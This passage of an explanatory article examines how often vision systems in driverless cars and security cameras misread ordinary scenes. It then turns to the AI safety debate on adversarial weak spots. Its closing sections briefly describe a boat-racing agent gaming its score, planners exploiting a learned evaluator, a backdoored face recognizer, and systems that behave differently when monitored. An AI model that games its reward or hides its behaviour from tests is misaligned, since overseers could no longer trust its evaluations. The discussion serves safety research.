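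These statements can both be true. Most of the incidents could have happened between November 2025 and March 2026, before later improvements took effect. The absence of citations doesn't prove that the problem has ended, because a car can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation. The larger number of incidents after the update doesn't show that the cars became worse, because nearly a year passed between the update and the query. NHTSA has not published its total, as Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But if the reports are accurate, the November update did not stop Waymos from passing school buses.

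## How often do such misreadings happen in use?

The known incidents don't show how often deployed systems misread ordinary scenes. A rate is the number of misreadings per camera frame, hour or mile, and a list of incidents doesn't include the total frames, hours or miles. It also leaves out most of the misreadings, because people film, report and investigate the striking ones. Someone may film a car that mistakes the moon for a traffic light, but passengers may never know if their car briefly labels a bin as a pedestrian and drives past it.

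The number of known incidents doesn't show how often misreadings happen unless the share that people report is also known. Ten known incidents could come from 1,000 misreadings if people reported 1% of them, or from a million if they reported 0.001%. The three main public sources of data in the US are crash reports, owner complaints and companies' own safety figures, and each misses different things.

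### What crash reports capture

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes, so its data exclude misreadings that don't cause a crash. If a car drives itself without supervision, the company must report crashes that cause injury or property damage above a threshold. If a driver has to supervise the system, as with Tesla's FSD, the company must report a crash only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Both requirements apply only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

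Some reportable crashes are also missing. Many cars with driver assistance belong to private owners and send little data to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. A company whose cars send back more data can therefore report more crashes than a competitor with the same safety record. NHTSA warns against treating the reports as representative of all crashes. It also doesn't require companies to say how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the counts can't be converted into rates. Companies can ask the agency to keep the written account of a crash confidential, which is where a misreading would most likely appear.

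The reports also include many minor events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, describes its study of them in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers examined reports from 2021 to 2024 and found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They estimated that a person would probably have reported only 22% of these to the police.

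NHTSA's inquiry into FSD in low visibility identified nine crashes, but the true number may be higher. The agency learned of two from Tesla, seven from reports under the order or from the press, and none from owner complaints. In March 2026 it said that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. According to Jalopnik, a separate investigation concerns long delays in Tesla's crash reports.

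### Phantom braking

Owner complaints can reveal misreadings that don't cause a crash. The best example is phantom braking, in which a car slows sharply for no apparent reason. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's 2021–2022 Model 3 and Model Y after receiving 354 complaints in nine months.

When the investigation closed on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints from owners and 25,731 incidents from Tesla. The agency's total is 25,900 incidents, less than the sum of its sources, presumably because some incidents came from more than one source. Owner complaints alone would have revealed fewer than one in 20 of the known incidents. None of the known incidents involved a crash or an injury.

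Even the larger count doesn't show how often misreadings happen. It comes to one reported incident for every 27 cars over several years, but a report may describe a single event or a problem that occurred every week, and many drivers who noticed a brief slowdown probably didn't report it.

Changes in the number of complaints are also hard to interpret. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints increased when Tesla switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, which suggests that the cameras alone made more mistakes. But complaints also increased after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking the same year, and publicity can prompt owners to complain even if their cars behave no differently.

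Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), NHTSA credited software updates that Tesla released in early 2022 and judged the demonstrated risk to be low. Such a steep fall probably reflects a real improvement, though some owners may also have got used to the fault and stopped reporting it.

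The Brake Report, a trade publication, attributes the braking to driver-assistance software that misread the road ahead. But drivers who file complaints can usually report only what the car did, not what the software detected. Some of the cars may have slowed because of a wrong speed limit in their data, or because the software reacted too cautiously to something it had identified correctly. Without the camera images, nobody can say how many of the 25,900 incidents involved natural adversarial inputs.

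### From frames to fleets

Without reliable counts, simple arithmetic can at least show how many misreadings a given error rate would produce. Suppose a car's vision system processes ten frames a second and badly misreads one frame in a million. It processes 36,000 frames an hour, so it will misread one about every

1,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 28 hours

of driving. A fleet that drives 30,000 hours a day processes 1.08 billion frames and misreads about 1,080 of them. Such a fleet is quite realistic. The 3,791 vehicles in Waymo's May 2026 recall would reach that total if each drove for eight hours a day.

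The error rate of one in a million is an assumption. The classifier Greedy Soups made obvious mistakes on about 0.5% of photographs in a relabelled part of ImageNet. At that rate, a car would misread a frame every 20 seconds, and the fleet would misread 5.4 million frames a day. A driving system's error rate is surely far lower, because it trains on road scenes and needs to distinguish far fewer kinds of object. The estimate ranges from 1,080 to 5.4 million misread frames a day depending on the error rate, which nobody outside the company can measure.

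Errors tend to last for several frames, so the 1,080 misread frames would make up fewer separate events. If each event lasts ten frames, there would be 108 events a day.

### Why most misreadings cause no incident

A car's software normally tracks objects over time rather than acting on a single frame, so a label that appears for a tenth of a second may have no effect. If the software acted on an error only when it appeared in two successive frames, and errors were independent, the rate would fall from one in a million to at most one in a trillion. Such a pair would occur about once every two and a half years across the whole fleet. In practice the benefit is much smaller, because errors in neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. Tracking can also fail, as in Tempe, where Uber's system discarded the pedestrian's past positions each time it changed her label.

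A second type of sensor can catch some errors that tracking misses. The moon may look like an amber light to a camera, but lidar will detect no object there. The designer still has to decide what the car should do when its sensors disagree. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle will make fewer needless stops than one that brakes when either does, but it will miss more real obstacles. The Tesla in the Williston crash required this kind of agreement for objects it couldn't classify.

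A detailed map provides another check. If the map shows no traffic light on a stretch of road, the software can treat a detected one as a possible error. The map is less useful for things that appear without warning, such as a temporary stop sign at roadworks, which the car has to obey even though it isn't on the map.

Cautious planning can also make a misreading harmless. A car that slows when it is unsure gives its sensors time to get a better view. But a car that slows for every doubtful object will often brake unnecessarily, and Uber delayed emergency braking in Tempe because it feared such false alarms.

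These checks are weakest when a static scene keeps producing the same error. A stop sign printed on a billboard looks like a stop sign in every frame, so tracking raises the software's confidence score for the mistaken detection. The view changes as the car approaches, which may correct the error in time. But every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake there. If 200 cars in a fleet pass the billboard each day, it can cause 200 misreadings a day. The repetition also makes the problem easier to find, and the company can then add the billboard to its map. A picture of a stop sign on the back of a moving lorry would be harder to fix this way.

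### What a run without failures can prove

A company could try to show that failures are rare by driving a long way without one. Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run that long without failure would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

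After 3 million miles without a failure, a company can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about one per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injury and crash rates take fewer miles to test because injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths. All the figures in the table are for 95% confidence.

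| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, assuming no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The system's rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

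The 275 million miles is a minimum, since it assumes no deaths. After one death, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and the company would need about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update may raise or lower it, which would make the older version's miles weaker evidence about the new one.

By the same rule, if people checked a million frames and found no serious misreadings, the upper bound on their rate would be three per million. That would still allow about 3,240 misread frames a day in the example fleet. The true bound would be higher, because a million frames from one car is only 28 hours of video and contains many near-copies, which provide much less evidence than a million independent pictures.

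### Driverless mileage and crash rates in 2026

Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles with no deaths. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused a death or serious injury, but its published rates combine the two, so they don't show whether it has met the no-deaths requirement. The company also compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets in its own cities, whereas Kalra and Paddock used a rate for the whole US.

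Waymo's figures are much more informative about outcomes more common than deaths. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Three crashes involving serious injury or death is a small number, but the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for those that people never report to the police. It did not adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes, which should make those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

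The IIHS study is a partly independent check, since it relied on Waymo for the mileage. It found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to compare, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Other companies didn't publish their driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for them.

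Tesla has also claimed that FSD is much safer than human driving. In a letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office calls the analysis behind those claims weak and misleading, and urges NHTSA to examine them and strengthen its reporting requirements. The letter is a political document and contains no better estimate.

The low crash rates are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on similar roads, but they don't measure how often the cars misread a scene. Many of the crashes may not have involved a misreading by the car. Of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, which can happen when somebody drives into a Waymo that has stopped correctly. They can also happen when a Waymo misreads the scene and brakes for nothing, and the category doesn't distinguish between these cases.

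Most misreadings would not affect these rates. At 25 mph, the example fleet covers 750,000 miles a day. With Waymo's injury-crash rate, it would have about one injury crash every two days. In the same two days, it would misread more than 2,000 frames at a rate of one per million. Even if every injury crash began with a misreading, doubling the number of harmless misreadings would hardly change the crash rate. Crash rates can also miss faults like Waymo's failures to stop for school buses, since the company reported no collisions when it filed its recall.

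### Searching driving logs for rare scenes

Developers have recordings of ordinary driving as well as crashes, so they can search for difficult scenes before anyone reports a problem. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public dataset for testing systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions.

The researchers used written rules and AI models to search for ten kinds of scene, such as construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. They also picked some difficult scenes by hand. The rules relied on automatic labels for the objects present, their movement and their position on the map. In a case study, the search narrowed 6,391,012 miles of recent driving to 6,888, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept 30% of them, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 of the original total.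 The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with video from eight cameras at ten frames a second.

At that frequency, the example fleet would drive about 240 miles a day through such scenes, so the company's cars would encounter daily a scene that one driver might see only a few times a year.

The 0.03% is the frequency of rare scenes, which cars don't necessarily misread. The car may have identified the animal or the construction zone correctly and handled it well, and in some of the recordings a person was driving. Misreadings can also occur in scenes that look normal, such as the moon over an empty road, which wouldn't obviously fit any of the rules.

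The search method may also miss some of the worst misreadings. If the automatic labelling fails to detect a sofa on the road, a rule that looks for unusual objects won't find that scene. People can pick out such scenes by hand, but only if they notice them. To measure prevalence, a company would also need to take a random sample of its driving, have people label what was there and compare their labels with what the car detected at the time. The sample would have to be very large, because if one frame in a million were misread, most hours of video would contain no misreadings.

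### False alarms in weapon detection

Security cameras raise a different problem, because the thing that the system looks for is extremely rare. Even a system that almost never mistakes a harmless object for a gun can produce mostly false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(gun | alarm) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of sightings that show a gun, s is the share of guns that the system detects, and f is the share of harmless sightings that trigger an alarm.

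Suppose a school district's cameras record a million sightings of people a day, and the software raises a false alarm on one harmless sighting in 100,000. That makes ten false alarms a day, or 1,800 in a school year of 180 days. Suppose also that a gun appears in one sighting that year and that the software has a 90% chance of detecting it. The probability that any given alarm is real is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 1,800) ≈ 0.0005

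or one in 2,000. The supplier could truthfully say that its software classified more than 99.99% of sightings correctly.

This is why such systems have people review the alarms. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and passed on every real one, the school would receive about 18 false alarms a year, and roughly one in 20 of the alarms it received would be real. The false alarm over a crisp packet at Kenwood High School would have been one of those 18, because it got past the supplier's reviewers.

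These numbers are only illustrative. To calculate its own rate, a district would need to count every alarm, including those that reviewers dismiss, and the hours of video the software monitored. News coverage provides neither number, and it rarely includes dismissed alarms, though it does report incidents in which armed police surround a teenager. Some false alarms would also not count as natural adversarial inputs, because a realistic toy gun or a blurred phone can fool people too.

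A supplier can reduce false alarms by requiring higher confidence before the software raises one, but the software will then miss more real guns. Those misses are even harder to count, because nobody reports a gun that went unnoticed.

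## Do weak spots matter when nobody is searching for them?

The dispute in AI safety over weak spots depends partly on how often ordinary variation leads a model into the ones that attackers use.

### What random noise finds

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how a model's errors under random noise relate to its errors on deliberately crafted inputs. It uses Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a small, independent random amount.

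They treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Changing the picture moves the point, and the distance it moves is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a flat boundary divides the points that the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. If the noise has standard deviation s and the model misclassifies a share m of the noisy copies of a picture, the nearest error lies at distance

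d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For m = 1%, Φ⁻¹(m) is −2.33, because such a variable has a 1% chance of falling below −2.33.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the noise has s = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the original picture. A typical input to an ImageNet classifier has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. A typical noise vector therefore has length 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy.

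The gap is so large because noise spreads the change over all 150,528 dimensions. A noisy copy is 38.8 away from the original but has moved only about 0.1 in any one direction, including the direction of the boundary. An attacker can move the image entirely in that direction.

The table applies the formula to lower error rates, again with s = 0.1.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error |
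|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million makes errors 10,000 times rarer but only doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

The formula works fairly well for real classifiers, even though a neural network's boundary isn't flat. For each picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a classifier misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the attack found an error close to the predicted distance. With s = 0.08, for example, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

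The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that at least half of the noisy copies themselves lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(m) of an error, even if the boundary isn't flat. A model that makes errors in noise must therefore have errors close to many noisy pictures. The reverse doesn't follow, because an error close to a picture may lie in a region too small for noise to hit.

### What random noise misses

Suppose the flat boundary is at distance 1. An attacker who knows its direction can cross it with changes nobody would see. Changing 43% of the pixel values by one step each, on the usual 0–255 scale for image files, moves the picture a distance of 1.

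Gaussian noise with s = 0.1 crosses the same boundary with probability Φ(−10), or about 10⁻²³. The example fleet in the previous section processes 1.08 billion frames a day, so it would average one such error every few hundred billion years.

A model can make almost no errors under random noise and still be easy to attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) describes an experiment with an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million test inputs. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, gives an extreme case. The fast gradient sign method computes individual points that an undefended model very often misclassifies, but random noise would practically never land on one because a point has no volume.

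### How ordinary variation differs from noise

Gaussian noise is a poor model of how photographs differ from one another. It changes every pixel value independently, whereas fog, a new background or a turned object changes thousands of values together. Ordinary variation can therefore move a picture far in some directions in pixel space and hardly at all in others.

The chance of crossing a flat boundary depends on how far ordinary variation moves pictures in the boundary's direction. If that movement has standard deviation t and the boundary is at distance d, the chance is Φ(−d/t). When d = 1, t = 0.1 gives the same 10⁻²³ as before, t = 0.2 gives about one in 3.5 million, and t = 0.5 gives 2.3%. If ordinary variation never moves pictures in that direction, the chance is zero. Researchers have to measure how models respond to ordinary changes, because a fivefold increase in t can turn an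 error that would practically never happen into a fairly common one.

Some changes cause errors even when nobody intends them to. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy pictures, and it got 57% of very noisy test pictures right. After JPEG compression, the usual way to make image files smaller, it got only 10% of them right. In one case its output changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, although people can hardly see the difference. Compression leaves a regular pattern, which may push many pictures the same way. But these pictures already had heavy artificial noise, so the result doesn't show that compression lowers accuracy this much on clean photographs.

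Gilmer and colleagues made a classifier of handwritten digits fail by drawing a visible line across each digit at a random angle. Other researchers had trained the classifier to resist small crafted changes, and nobody had yet beaten it with such changes. Gilmer and colleagues needed a median of six tries to make it fail, and they used no knowledge of how it worked. A stray pen stroke could have a similar effect on a form.

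### Does resistance to attacks prevent natural failures?

Adversarial training is meant to make a model resist attacks by training it on crafted adversarial examples. If the same weaknesses caused natural failures and let crafted attacks succeed, this training should also reduce natural failures.

Adversarial training didn't help on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary one, a difference of about 37 of the 7,500 pictures. Because both scores are so close to chance, the test could have revealed a large improvement but not a large decline.

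Training on crafted attacks can lower or raise a model's score on ImageNet-A, evidently depending on the training method. In the 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues, CLIP models with extra training against such attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP. But AdvProp, which also trains on crafted examples, raised EfficientNet-B7's score.

Taori and colleagues looked for a relationship across many models. Models that are more accurate on ordinary pictures also tend to do better on shifted data, so the team measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

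ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted pictures, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy a standard model with the same acc₁ would have on the shifted pictures. The correlation between effective robustness to crafted attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, practically none. For artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, the correlation was 0.24.

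The result was different for near-identical video frames. When Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst of several neighbouring frames, adversarially trained models beat the accuracy predicted from their performance on ordinary frames by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. They usually weren't more accurate outright, because adversarial training had also lowered their accuracy on ordinary frames, which lowered the prediction.

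| Natural test | Adversarially trained models compared with the prediction | Compared with the same model without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, one ResNet-50 | Not calculated | 0.5 points lower |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | 6.7 points higher on average | 8.5 points lower on average (ResNet-50 models) |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | 4.9 points higher on average | 0.7 points lower on average (ResNet-50 models) |
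| ImageNet-R, the model furthest above the prediction | 22.7 points higher | 5.7 points higher |

Shankar and colleagues, who built the two video sets, saw this trade-off on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Their adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 classified 54.3% of the central frames correctly, and 40.8% when they counted the worst frame among similar ones. An ordinary ResNet-50, a smaller network, scored 67.5% and 52.5%. Adversarial training slightly reduced the accuracy lost between similar frames, but a user would still get more correct answers from the ordinary network.

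The gain on video makes sense because the worst-frame score works like a test against attacks, except that it takes the model's worst result over neighbouring frames instead of over every image within a small distance. Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer to similar images, so it should help more with video than with an unfamiliar kind of scene.

ImageNet-R fits this explanation less well. Its paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects look very different from photographs, yet some adversarially trained models did well on it. Adversarial training also doesn't help with every small change to an image. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures, but reduced accuracy on very low-contrast pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%.

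The two kinds of weakness overlap only partly. Most of these results come from models built in 2020 or earlier, so newer adversarial training methods may carry over better.

### The case that weak spots do harm without an opponent

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argue that systems in the open world must withstand rare events as well as attackers. People who cite natural adversarial inputs in support of this view rely on three premises:

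1. Ordinary conditions lead models into serious errors.
2. Widely used systems meet so many inputs that even rare errors keep happening.
3. Copies of the same model can fail together.

There is good evidence that image classifiers make serious errors under ordinary conditions. Expert reviewers found that one of the best classifiers of 2022 made obvious mistakes on about one in 200 pictures that nobody had selected for difficulty. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which an attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will misclassify the next picture. Any model with some errors on its test set is vulnerable to this attack, and it will make the same errors without an attacker.

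The examples in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* are less clear-cut. Some are stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a car that fails to recognize one has made a perception error. Others are stop signs that a driver should ignore, such as one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. A car that stops for the officer's sign has identified it correctly but made a bad decision, so better perception might not help.

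A system that processes a vast number of inputs will keep making rare errors, but processing more inputs raises the number of failures without raising the share of inputs that cause one. Total harm also depends on how much damage each failure does, and tracking, maps and other sensors can make a misreading harmless. Waymo's low injury rate shows that a system can have unknown weak spots and still injure people less often than human drivers do.

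Designers also have to plan for failures that perfect perception wouldn't prevent. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack a sign they should have. A car has to remain safe when a sign is missing, and the same precautions should help when its camera system fails to detect one. The argument from exposure is much stronger when such precautions aren't possible, and stronger still when a single failure would be disastrous.

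Identical copies of a system can all fail at the same time, a danger that a simple error rate doesn't capture. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the fleet averages one a day. If they all depend on a condition that reaches every car at once, all 10,000 cars fail together about once every 27 years on average. The long-run average is the same, but a city could deal with one stalled car a day far more easily than with 10,000 at once.

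Copies of a perception system fail together only if they receive similar inputs at about the same time. A misleading billboard fools one car after another, which gives the company time to notice. Smoke or a power cut, like the one that stalled Waymos in San Francisco, can affect cars across a whole city at once.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the 2010 Flash Crash as an example of failures that amplify one another. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, and their reactions to each other erased about a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. The crash shows that connected systems can turn a rare event into a very large one, but it is weaker evidence about misperception, since the trading systems may have read the prices correctly.

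### The case that only search makes weak spots dominate

People who think weak spots matter little without an attacker can accept that natural failures happen. They rely on a different set of premises:

1. Natural failures are ordinary errors that happen to be rare.
2. More data makes them rarer.
3. Weak spots dominate a system's behaviour only when something searches for them.

Shankar and colleagues write that small crafted changes usually cause no problem outside a fully adversarial setting, because they are unlikely to occur naturally. Goodfellow, in a section of the 2018 paper where he disagrees with his co-authors, separates everyday reliability from security. He writes that reliability depends on how often a model meets inputs that it gets wrong, while security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, work repeatedly and fool many models.

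Some evidence suggests that serious natural failures are part of a model's general error rate. In the expert review of two strong ImageNet classifiers, serious errors seemed to become rarer along with mild ones. These errors can still do harm, especially when the model is highly confident in a wrong answer and so gives no warning.

The evidence on data is more favourable to this side than it was in 2019, because models trained on larger and more varied datasets now do far better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Increasing the number of pictures alone helped less. One network trained on 300 million pictures scored 0.23 points below the ImageNetV2 accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score, while some trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above it. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness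 on ImageNetV2 (the difference between actual and predicted accuracy) stayed about the same, which suggests that adding more pictures of the same kind does not specifically protect against unfamiliar ones.

More data also helps least with the rarest scenes. A scene that appears once in 100 million web pictures would appear about 54 times in PE-core's 5.4 billion training pictures, but one that appears once in 10 billion would probably be missing. The model may still handle such a scene by generalizing from others, as people do, but the results on rare anatomy show that this isn't guaranteed.

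*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) argues that machine learning systems will remain vulnerable to rare, high-risk events however large they become, because researchers don't fully understand where such events come from. It hypothesizes that these events can arise in an unchanging environment when someone misjudges how likely an event is or how much harm it would do. If so, collecting more examples wouldn't necessarily correct the misjudgement. However, the hypothesis is about misjudging likelihood and harm, so it is only indirectly relevant to a classifier that mistakes a candle for a pumpkin.

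Simple arithmetic supports the premise about search. Suppose a system generates plans and scores them with a learned evaluator. Once in a million plans, the evaluator mistakenly scores a harmful plan higher than any good plan could score. The table compares carrying out every plan with carrying out only the highest-scoring one.

| Plans generated | Harmful plans with a mistaken top score, on average | Share of actions that are harmful if the system carries out every plan | Chance that its action is harmful if it carries out only the top-scoring plan |
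|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | One in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | One in a million | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | One in a million | 99.995% |

A fleet that drives more has more failures, but they remain a tiny share of what it does, just as they would if a planner carried out every plan it considered. When a planner searches for the plan its evaluator scores highest, it favours plans that the evaluator overrates by mistake, so a flaw that would rarely matter by chance decides almost every action.

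The same reasoning affects whether developers should use adversarial training. Suppose a defence costs a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points on attacked ones. It improves overall accuracy only if the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

a / (a + b)

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 50 breaks even when attackers supply 3.8% of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real models in which one defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice, however often they were present. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so a system whose attackers could do great damage might need a defence even if attacks were rare. If nobody attacks, a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy only adds errors.

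### When the system does the searching

An AI system can search for another system's weak spots even when nobody intends an attack. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes a neural network that has learned to estimate how good an outcome is, and a second AI system whose task is to maximize that estimate. The second system has an incentive to find outcomes that the network overrates, which work much like crafted adversarial examples.

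The paper gives a simpler example from a boat-racing game. The AI player's designers wanted it to finish the race, but trained it to get a high score. It scored well while going the wrong way, crashing into other boats and catching fire. Training rewarded any behaviour that exploited the scoring rule, so nobody had to attack it.

If weak spots dominate only when something searches for them, they are less of a concern for a camera system that labels whatever passes in front of it than for a system that optimises against a learned evaluator, because optimisation can find weak spots in the evaluator that ordinary inputs would almost never reach. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to make learned evaluators resistant to attack and to test them regularly for loopholes.

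Other alignment researchers, such as Alex Turner in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, would rather avoid the search. A comment on the essay explains how an agent might do this. An agent that runs through every possible plan predicts what would happen if it carried out each one, but not what would happen if it chose its plans by this method. If it predicted that too, it could foresee that an exhaustive search would turn up a plan that fools its evaluator, and it would choose another way to plan.

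Critics of such proposals doubt that a highly capable agent could do without this kind of search. Training by trial and error favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that fools the evaluator, whether or not the agent deliberately looks for it. Supporters can reply that the evaluator only has to be right about the plans the agent actually produces, which is easier if training keeps the agent's behaviour close to what people have already checked and if people keep correcting the evaluator. Much then depends on how hard the agent optimises, which tests on image classifiers don't measure.

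*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that if the main AI system has the right goals but an attacker could exploit it, it "would not necessarily pose a danger", particularly if it can improve itself and repair its own weaknesses. The essay also considers the possibility that even superintelligent systems could never become fully resistant to attack. They might then exploit one another constantly, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to leave each other alone.

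According to FAR AI, developers can deal with vulnerable systems either by trying to remove the weak spots or by designing alignment methods that still work when some components have them. FAR AI prefers the second approach because few people have worked on it and it seems feasible. Designers of driverless cars follow a similar principle when they plan for misread signs.

### What image classifiers can show about motives

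A classifier that uses feeders to recognize hummingbirds is right on most of its training pictures but wrong on an empty feeder. Training can leave such a flaw in place, high average accuracy can hide it, and an ordinary scene can expose it without any attacker. This is a limited analogy for a misaligned motive, which is a capable AI system's tendency to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Such a system could likewise learn a goal that produces good behaviour throughout training and bad behaviour in a new situation.

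The analogy holds only for the first mistake. After a classifier mislabels one picture, its next error may be unrelated. A system with a wrong goal could take many steps towards it and work around obstacles. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses the term "competent errors" for cases where an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. For example, an automated assistant might know how to book a flight but choose the wrong destination. Better perception wouldn't correct this error, and greater skill could make its consequences worse.

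Estimates of prevalence also assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which may not hold for a system with motives. It does hold for an image classifier, so researchers can estimate its error rate from a random sample of pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues describe simulated organisms that evolved to detect when researchers were monitoring them and to "play dead" until the test was over. They also cite Volkswagen, which designed cars to get past emissions monitors. If an AI system behaved differently during tests, even a very large sample could misrepresent how it behaves in use.

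Classifiers also don't show how easily chance would trigger harmful behaviour in such a system. The same paper describes a face recognition system in which someone planted a hidden trigger during training, so that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery but otherwise works normally. Accidental activation could be common or practically impossible, depending on the jewellery. A misaligned motive might likewise appear in many everyday situations or only in one that almost never occurs, and we can't tell which from the error rate on dragonfly photographs.

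Researchers can study this more directly with systems that act over many steps. They could put an agent in a simulated environment where misreading its input would lead to different behaviour than having the wrong goal, then correct the misreading and see whether its behaviour changes.
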